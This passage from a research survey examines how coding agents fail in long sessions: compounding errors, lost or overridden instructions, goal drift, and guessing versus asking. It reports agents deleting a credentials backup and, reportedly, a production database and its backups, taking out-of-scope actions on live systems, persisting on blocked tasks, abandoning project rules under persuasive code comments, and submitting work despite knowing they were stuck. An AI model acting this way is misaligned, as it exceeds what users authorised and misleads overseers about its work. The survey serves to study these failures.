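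This test gave the model a shortened, labelled transcript in a new prompt and allowed only eight responses per attempt. A model reading hundreds of its own steps in a long session might behave differently. Still, in the most relevant test on coding agents, seeing a failure did not make the next attempt worse. In a small trial in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), with 20 attempts per condition, clearing the context changed how agents failed but did not make them succeed more often.

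### The arithmetic of unchecked steps

Long runs would often fail even if errors never encouraged one another. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. That chance reaches one half when

n = ln(½) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, this gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

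| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance of success falls to half | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete a run ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

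Neither assumption holds for real agents. In most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from mistakes, yet the formula would count each of those runs as a failure. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, and in 21% of those where they recovered from none. The formula predicts zero for both groups. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixed four out of five of its mistakes, its chance of success would fall to half after about 346 steps, rather than 69.

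Errors also come in clusters, so they are not independent. If the error rates that Rahman and colleagues measured after correct and wrong steps held throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long term. Independent errors at that average rate would leave 9% of 50-step runs free of mistakes. With clustering, about 22% would be free of mistakes, and the errors would be concentrated in the rest.

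Errors in the code can last a long time. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to software in stages, building on their own earlier work. After a failed stage, agents left the earlier error unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

Success also depends heavily on the problem. Ye and colleagues retried each of their 181 failures five times, each time with different information about the failure. In 63 cases no retry succeeded, and in 17 all five did. If every retry had the average 36% chance of success, no retry would have succeeded in about 19 cases, and all five would have succeeded in only one. A single value of p hides these differences, so pⁿ is more useful as a warning about leaving steps unchecked than as a forecast for any particular run.

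### No point at which to stop

An agent repairing a bug can stop when the tests pass, but many requests have no such stopping point. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, can go on indefinitely. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) used refactoring to test whether coding agents leave code alone when they should.

In one experiment, a simulated developer asked coding agents for refactoring ten times in the same session and never said what to change or why. The agents were Codex, with three GPT models, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. They worked on 50 short, clean programs and ten highly graded student projects. Standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request and barely changed after that.

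The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 first declined to edit at about the third request on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until the tenth or close to it. Before they first stopped, the models had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the short programs originally contained. On the larger student projects, they had changed fewer lines than the originals contained. GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements that it had added earlier to each short program.

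An agent that stopped editing could start again. After its first refusal, Opus 4.8 changed nearly seven times the original number of lines in the short programs. On the student projects, it also edited the code in 72% of the turns where its text seemed to say that no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues found those statements with a keyword search, so the figure may include turns where the agent made an edit and then wrote that the code was now fine.

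In a smaller test with GPT-5.5 on one program, higher reasoning effort led to more undoing and redoing. Jiang and colleagues interpret the behaviour as sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. Earlier research links sycophancy to training on human approval, but they did not test that link. The simulated developer asked for all of these edits, and the researchers describe the set-up as deliberately demanding. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to an insistent user than of why an agent would circle on its own.

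*Knowing When to Stop* covers the case where the user asks only once. The researchers blocked otherwise solvable repairs, for example by making the source folder read-only, and identified the step at which the agent had enough evidence to tell that it needed outside help. After that step, agents made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it in most of their runs. The researchers suspect that training agents to complete tasks teaches them to persist, but they did not vary the training. When they added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions for using it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. Much of the persistence therefore depended on what ways the harness gave agents to end a run.

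## How the original request is lost in a long session

An agent can also make steady progress on the wrong job. In the bug-fix example, it might rewrite the weekly report long after the developer asked it to leave that report alone. The instruction may have had too little influence among 150,000 tokens of code and logs, or a newer message, such as a failing test, may have outweighed it. The agent may have misunderstood the job early on and based all its later work on that mistake. Or the harness may have compacted the session into a summary that left the instruction out. Unless a summary dropped it, the instruction is still in the context, and the agent could probably quote it if asked.

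### Instructions that agents break in short sessions

Agents break many instructions even when the session is short. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues, each with about eight constraints on how to do the work, such as leaving certain files alone, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or listing the commands they had run. A language model wrote the constraints, following the kinds of demands that developers make of agents. All the constraints were in the opening message, and the researchers excluded very large changes.

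The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source harness Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every constraint on only 19.0% of tasks. If it had met each of eight constraints with an independent 70% probability, it would have met all eight on about 6% of tasks. The actual rate was higher, so its failures were concentrated in some tasks.

The 19.0% is also a harsh count. Some instructions ranked two conflicting constraints, and the count still penalised the agent for giving up the lower-ranked one. Five engineers checked a sample and judged 94% of the constraints feasible, so a few may have been impossible to meet.

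The constraints hardly affected whether the software worked. Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of the tasks with them and 45.3% without. In at least a quarter of its runs, it passed the project's tests but missed at least one constraint, which a developer who looked only at the tests would not have noticed.

Across seven somewhat weaker models, agents did best on constraints about dependencies (72.4%), security and dangerous operations (68.7%), and which parts of the code to change (66.6%). They did worst on constraints about what to include in the final report (41.0%). When an instruction required two things in a set order, they complied 46.7% of the time.

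A language model also sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause, attributing 38.2% to the agent not noticing the constraint and 21.9% to the agent giving it low priority. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are guesses based on the record of each run.

If an agent breaks an instruction at step 200, that is weak evidence that the session's length was the cause, because the agent might have broken the same instruction at step 5. To measure the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change only the amount of text around it.

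### The effect of length alone

Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token influences the next one. Every earlier token gets a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In a simplified case, an instruction has score s and each of N other tokens has score zero. The instruction's weight is then

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

With s = 8, the instruction gets about 60% of the weight among 2,000 other tokens but only 1.5% among 200,000. The formula shows only why more text means more competition for weight. An old instruction doesn't have to lose this much weight in a real model, which has many attention components and can learn to give important text much higher scores.

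*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this competition explains the errors that models make with long inputs. The researchers inserted filler between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. They also asked two small open-weight models to recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

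The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked the models from attending to the filler, so that the only difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. On a task that involved adding three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's from 66% to 32%. Competition for attention can't explain these drops, because the models could no longer attend to the filler. Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier work that attributes such failures to training, which leaves models worse at handling some distances between pieces of text than others.

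Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly, but it lost seven points on word problems and three on programming. Gemini 2.0 lost about two points on programming and improved on the word problems. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and 30,000 tokens is short for a coding session.

Blank space is also easier to ignore than the contents of a real session. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma works on search tools for AI applications, so it has an interest in shorter contexts. It hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question about it. In one test, the sentence gave the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma then added similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as the best writing advice from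 a college professor or the worst from the classmate.

Adding one near miss to the text lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer texts. Accuracy also fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence shared less wording. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

After a few attempts to fix a date function, the context may hold the original, two failed versions and the current one, all nearly identical. The agent may also have to apply an instruction about "reports" to a file that never uses the word. Chroma's results suggest that both situations get harder as the context grows, although its tests didn't involve coding agents.

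Developers sometimes check on an agent by asking it to repeat its instructions. The experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that this check is unreliable, because a model can recite a text perfectly and still fail to use it.

### When newer text outweighs an older instruction

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested how a coding agent handles old instructions that conflict with new text. They put a rule in the project's AGENTS.md file, which OpenCode loads into the system message, and then made 12 feature requests in the same project. In some runs, the code the agent had to edit contained comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice from the legal department. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each condition.

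In one project, the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, but the comments urged the agent to check again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and every time from the ninth request on. Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok broke it in one of the ten runs, but at every request in that run. In another project, where the rule was to send raw user data, comments about privacy took GPT-5 mini from no violations to nearly constant ones.

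When the test was reversed, so that the rule required security and the comments favored speed or convenience, the models rarely broke the rule. Grok was a partial exception, because comments about usefulness persuaded it to break a privacy rule. The agents abandoned a rule mainly when the new text appealed to values they had already learned in training, so forgetting alone does not explain why they broke it.

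The comments also accumulated as the requests went on, so GPT-5 mini may have broken the rule because it had read more arguments against it, rather than because the rule was further back. Some of these violations are also hard to condemn, since a careful programmer who found a legal notice forbidding what AGENTS.md required would stop and ask.

An earlier experiment tried to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its content. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a simulated share portfolio with a fixed goal, such as maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The models received emails and news stories that promoted the opposite goal. Drift was measured as the share of the budget that an undisturbed agent invested in line with its goal, minus the share that an agent under pressure did. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the drift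 would be 0.2.

When the system message simply stated that the goal was profit, drift after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models from 2024. Adding a few sentences to say that profit was the only goal removed most of this drift.

In a harder version, the agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to the main one. GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell the old ones.

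Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly fell far below its earlier level, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be continuing their own earlier pattern of behaviour, much as the models did in Sinha and colleagues' addition experiment. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

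*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted under the pressure alone in 30 rounds.

Many models drifted when they took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test.

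Part of this failure came from an unclear instruction. Some models invested new money correctly but left the old shares alone. GPT-5 mini did better when the system message explicitly covered existing holdings.

In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the system message after 15 rounds and left the history in place. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet switched to the new one. A developer who edits a project's standing instructions mid-session may run into the same problem, because the context still contains many steps taken under the old instructions.

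### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

Developers often explain what they want over several messages. If the agent starts work after the first one, it has to guess the rest, and its guesses stay in the context after the developer provides the actual details.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when a request is spread over several messages. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one word problem, the user first asked only how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

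The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the instruction was spread over several messages, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received it all at once. On the Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4% to 68.1% and GPT-4.1 from 96.6% to 72.6%. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, spreading the instruction over just two messages made the results unreliable.

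Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to compare a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) dropped by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because models tended to offer a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then patch that solution instead of starting again. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

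Two ways of restating the request recovered some of the loss. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
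| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In both the second and last rows, the final message to the model contained every piece of the instruction. In the last row, the context also held the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. It scored lower even though it had more than one chance to answer correctly, since a conversation ended as a success as soon as any answer was correct.

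This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which seeing a failed repair did not make the next attempt worse. But they labelled the transcript as a failure and put it in a new prompt, while nothing in the conversations marked the early answers as wrong.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from unreliability in the models themselves. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Their view fits fairly well with the large drop in reliability and small drop in best-case performance.

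Training can also close most of the gap, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a model that saw the complete instruction to teach a copy of itself that saw only the pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message scores. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even frontier models still had the gap. However, the 39% average for the 2025 models should not be applied to current ones.

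The simulated user also supplied missing details without running the code, unlike a developer with a coding agent, who can see a wrong guess exposed by a failing test. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse than their simulations, because their simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed. Whether a coding agent does better or worse than the simulations probably depends on whether the tests cover its guesses.

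### What a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove an instruction entirely, because the model summarizes the session before it is clear what the remaining work will require. For example, a summary written while the agent is working on the monthly report may omit "Leave the weekly report as it is" as a minor detail. Code with Andrea, a programming site, warns that developers who compact without a clear aim are trusting the agent to decide which details matter.

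The loss is also hard to detect. If an agent overlooks an instruction that is still in its context, a reminder may be enough. But once a summary has dropped the instruction, an agent asked to list its instructions will give the remaining ones, with no sign that one is missing. The risk also grows over a session, because an instruction with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

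There is much less evidence that this happens often in practice than there is on length or conversation. Anthropic's guide warns that compaction may lose detailed early instructions, but it gives no rate. The harness appeared to cause 6.9% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues sorted. That category combines cut-off context with conflicting system messages and tool limits, and the tasks were too small to show what happens after several compactions.

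A convincing test would stop a session at a given step, continue it once with the full history and once with the summary, and count the instructions broken in each case. None of the studies described here did this. Either version could break fewer instructions, because a summary may lose some of them but also removes failed attempts and outdated files and shortens the context.

A model can perform much better when it works from only the relevant text. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant facts from about 26,000 tokens and then solve mathematics problems from that copy alone, which raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The facts in those problems were clearly marked, so choosing what to keep was easier than it is for a model summarising a day of programming.

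### Long coding sessions and the 100,000-token rule

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over much longer series of requests. Each agent built a small web server from a written description and then received up to 100 further messages, each asking for five changes. A test suite checked the whole server after every message, and a single failure ended the run. The study covered seven open-weight models in six harnesses.

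GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness, the best combination, got through an average of 6.2 rounds without test results to learn from. Many of the first failures broke a rule in the original description, such as by accepting an empty value in a required field. The description stayed in the project folder throughout, and Sobal and colleagues infer that agents attended less to it as the context grew.

They did not test that explanation, and forgetting isn't needed to explain the average. An agent that forgot nothing but had a constant 86% chance of getting each round right would also last 6.2 rounds on average. The server also grew with each round, which gave the agent more to break.

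Test results made a large difference. In OpenCode, GLM-5 lasted 4.5 rounds without them. It lasted 57 rounds with detailed error messages and two retries per round, but only 10.7 when the messages showed just that something had failed. A detailed error message identifies the requirement the agent has missed when the agent can act on it, so these figures are consistent with lost instructions, but coding mistakes alone would produce much the same figures.

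Compaction caused some failures in these runs that were unrelated to lost details. Nemotron Super and Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes tried to use tools instead of writing the summary, which OpenCode treated as an error. In the version with up to ten retries, this error ended eight of Nemotron's 20 runs and five of Qwen's.

Agents can also leave a request unfinished because they never found all the code it affected. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents design proposals of about 5,000 words for large software projects. The best agents, which used Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks. The paper attributes the largest failures to missing some of the places that needed changes. Success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points when the researchers gave three agents a list of the relevant files and descriptions of the interfaces, information that a reminder of the original request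 would not have supplied.

Practitioners often reduce this to a token count. Code with Andrea describes a "smart zone", usually roughly the first 100,000 tokens, in which an agent still follows instructions reliably. The article gives no measurements and promotes its author's toolkit for splitting work into shorter sessions.

The experiments don't support a fixed token limit for sessions. Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half its accuracy on simple sums within about 7,000 tokens of essays, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its investment goal past 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o became unreliable after two short messages when the first was incomplete. Chroma found that accuracy declined at different rates depending on the model, the question and the surrounding text. A limit of 100,000 tokens may suit one developer's model and projects, but a session can go wrong long before that if it contains an uncorrected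 guess.

Code with Andrea also repeats the idea that a model has an "instruction budget", a limit on how many rules it can follow at once. In the OpenCode runs by Zhu and colleagues, agents met every constraint in 11.2% of tasks with the simplest sets of linked constraints and 4.2% of tasks with the most complex. This drop does not establish a budget, because a longer list is harder to complete perfectly even if the agent follows each item equally well. When a single instruction combined two to five constraints, agents met 60% to 68% of them, with no steady decline as the number grew.

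## What agents do when instructions leave gaps

When the instructions leave something out, as with the date range in the bug fix, the agent has to look for evidence, ask or guess. Repeating the instructions can help when an agent drifts from them, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

Such gaps are common. On average, each task in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) left out 4.53 points that a correct solution depended on. Many coding benchmarks remove the gaps before testing. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) gave agents the problem statement, the requirements and a description of the interfaces to measure repair work without ambiguity.

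### Gaps in the goal, the permitted scope and the facts

Some instructions leave the goal unclear. One request in *ClarEval* (2026), for example, was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, a weaker model, sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.

Instructions can state a task without saying what the agent may touch while doing it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A check that tested only whether the junk files were gone would have passed.

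Some gaps are missing facts about the code or the machine, such as which file contains the faulty function. The agent can usually find these facts by searching. If it assumes an answer instead, it may adopt a false premise like those in the failed Terminal-Bench runs. Searching helps less with the other gaps, because the project may not record what the developer wants or is willing to lose.

### Out-of-scope actions on ordinary tasks

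Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive files such as login keys. Every task in their benchmark could be completed without such an action. After each run, they used fixed rules to check the files and the log.

One study used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the request that were identical except for a block stating what the user had authorised. It ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and measured the share of runs with an out-of-scope action.

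| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues present this as a warning about measurement, because an agent that has the statement can match its actions against the text without working out where the limits are. GLM-4.6's perfect score may therefore show obedience rather than judgement. Obedience is still useful to a developer, but only for the dangers the developer thought to write down.

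The size of the effect is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and when MiniMax was tested again without the statement, using a different random seed, its rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, files and distractions, an explicit statement lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

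More precise statements may work better. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that agents proposed no actions labelled out of scope once the request stated the relevant rules, but the researchers had taken those rules from the answer key.

The harness made a larger difference than the statement did in the 500 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The overstepping figures for OpenHands leave out runs that timed out. Across the three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% and 69.9%). The overstepping rates are probably a little high, because two people who reviewed a sample of 50 runs confirmed only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

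### Vague requests on live systems

Mistakes about scope do more damage when an agent operates running software. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether the action affected a contained or a shared system. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek V4 and could act without anyone's approval.

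In the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination of model and harness. As a share of all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%, because in many runs the agents did not act. Both ranges also depend on how many of the requests the researchers made vague.

An unclear target did the most harm. When the request gave the target's exact name, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended with the right change and nothing more. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% did. Nobody could reliably pick the right object from such a phrase, so it matters more that the agents often acted anyway. They acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest description, compared with 70.9% of runs with an exact name.

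The potential damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems, where a mistake would affect other people and could not be undone.

The test used small or inexpensive models on simulated systems, and a real operator would often have other clues to the target. But in 2026, a Cursor agent at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on, reportedly deleted the production database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. An agent can also exceed its instructions without doing damage, for example by adding an emoji reaction to its own pull request without permission.

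### How often agents ask

Agents can avoid wrong guesses by asking questions, but many rarely do. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing many of the error messages and code snippets. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and used the full report to answer the agents' questions. The agents almost never asked anything unless the prompt explicitly invited questions.

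The researchers then gave agents either the full or the shortened report at random. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one told it asking was critical to success. In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened reports on which the agent asked nothing in its first three turns, and "needless" is the share of full reports on which it asked something.

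| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

The stronger prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, and it made DeepSeek ask less. Only Sonnet 4 reduced both kinds of mistake.

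Later models also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The harness also affects how often a model asks. In their operations tests, Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but did not test this.

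Some gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries, each with three to five such gaps. One task required the agent to handle version numbers "appropriately", which could mean several things. Others left out a necessary value or contained two conflicting requirements.

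On the software tasks, four models (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) asked about 24% to 36% of the gaps, and 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant. They solved 67% to 85% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it.

That collapse partly results from the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure of the agents' judgement, but it is still low.

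Agents can also notice a gap and carry on regardless. In 45% of one class of failures, Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Training can help agents handle gaps better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped it with software.

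### What an answer is worth

To measure how much answers help, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask a simulated user questions about the shortened reports. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user was cooperative and knew which files needed changing, so real users would probably help less.

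Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a separate agent to spot gaps in the instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, this system solved 69.4% of incomplete SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The paper also reports that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

Answers matter even more when the agent is building something new. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace whose staff co-wrote the paper. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client without limit before it started coding, but not afterwards. The researchers compared three conditions for two of the models.

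| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| All the requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks on which the software passed every test. The gain from asking is unusually large, partly because the tests required particular commands and output formats that an agent could hardly have guessed. Even after asking questions, both models scored well below their results with complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that could ask questions, passed 67% of tasks.

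An answer also loses value as work proceeds. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depended on the missing information)

If 60% of an agent's steps so far have relied on a wrong assumption, the correct answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

To measure the decline, they supplied the missing information at set points, whether or not the agent had asked. On one set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the real goal solved 40% of tasks at least once in three tries. That rose to 78% when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about which data to use helped slightly until about halfway. Agents that received it near the end succeeded less often (25%) than agents that never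 received it (33%).

Late answers were less harmful in code repair. On SWE-bench Pro, agents that learned about a missing rule nine tenths of the way through still scored 68%, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. The samples are small, with only 18 variants of the code repair tasks, but the results suggest that agents should ask about the goal before they build anything. In sessions where the models chose to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%.

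### When guessing is better than asking

Questions take up the developer's time, and many are unnecessary. In Vijayvargiya's experiment, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task and Sonnet 4 asked four, but they got about the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, sometimes about details they could have read in the code, and some of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for a typical user to answer. Sonnet 4's average run also grew from 65 steps to 75 when it asked questions.

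Frequent requests can also make people less careful. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of the approved actions may have been fine, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" is likely to stop reading the prompts.

An agent can ask fewer questions by asking only when the answer would change what the program does. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this test to candidate questions and uses each reply to choose the next question or stop. With all four models tested, it struck the best balance of the methods compared between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

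Even a question that matters may not be worth asking if a wrong guess is cheap to fix. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the cost of finding and undoing the mistake, and c the cost of asking. If the developer's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of the developer's time. The agent is unsure how to order the columns in a report and has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, which would take the developer ten minutes to fix. Guessing loses two minutes on average, less than the interruption, so the agent should guess. But if deleting `.env.old` has a 1% chance of causing two eight-hour days of recovery work, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes, so the agent should ask.

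Version control makes many code edits easy to undo, which strengthens the case for guessing. Some gaps also don't matter, because the agent would have succeeded anyway. But L is small only if somebody notices the mistake, so an agent that guesses should list its assumptions where the developer will see them. A wrong guess can also remain in the conversation after the developer corrects it, as in the experiments by Laban and Hayashi. And version control cannot restore a file it never tracked, and files containing passwords are often untracked.

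Current agents can't be relied on to make this calculation themselves. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much acting on a user's request would mean "guessing on their behalf", and ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. The rating covers uncertainty but not possible damage, and possible damage hardly influenced the agents in the operations tests.

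*Clarification Budgets* (2026), a practitioner's article, argues that developers should set the policy outside the model because the model doesn't know enough about the product to weigh the consequences. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes one contained object, but want a person to approve changes to shared systems such as deployment and traffic control. On those systems, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 60% to 77% of runs.

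## Writing a specification before the code

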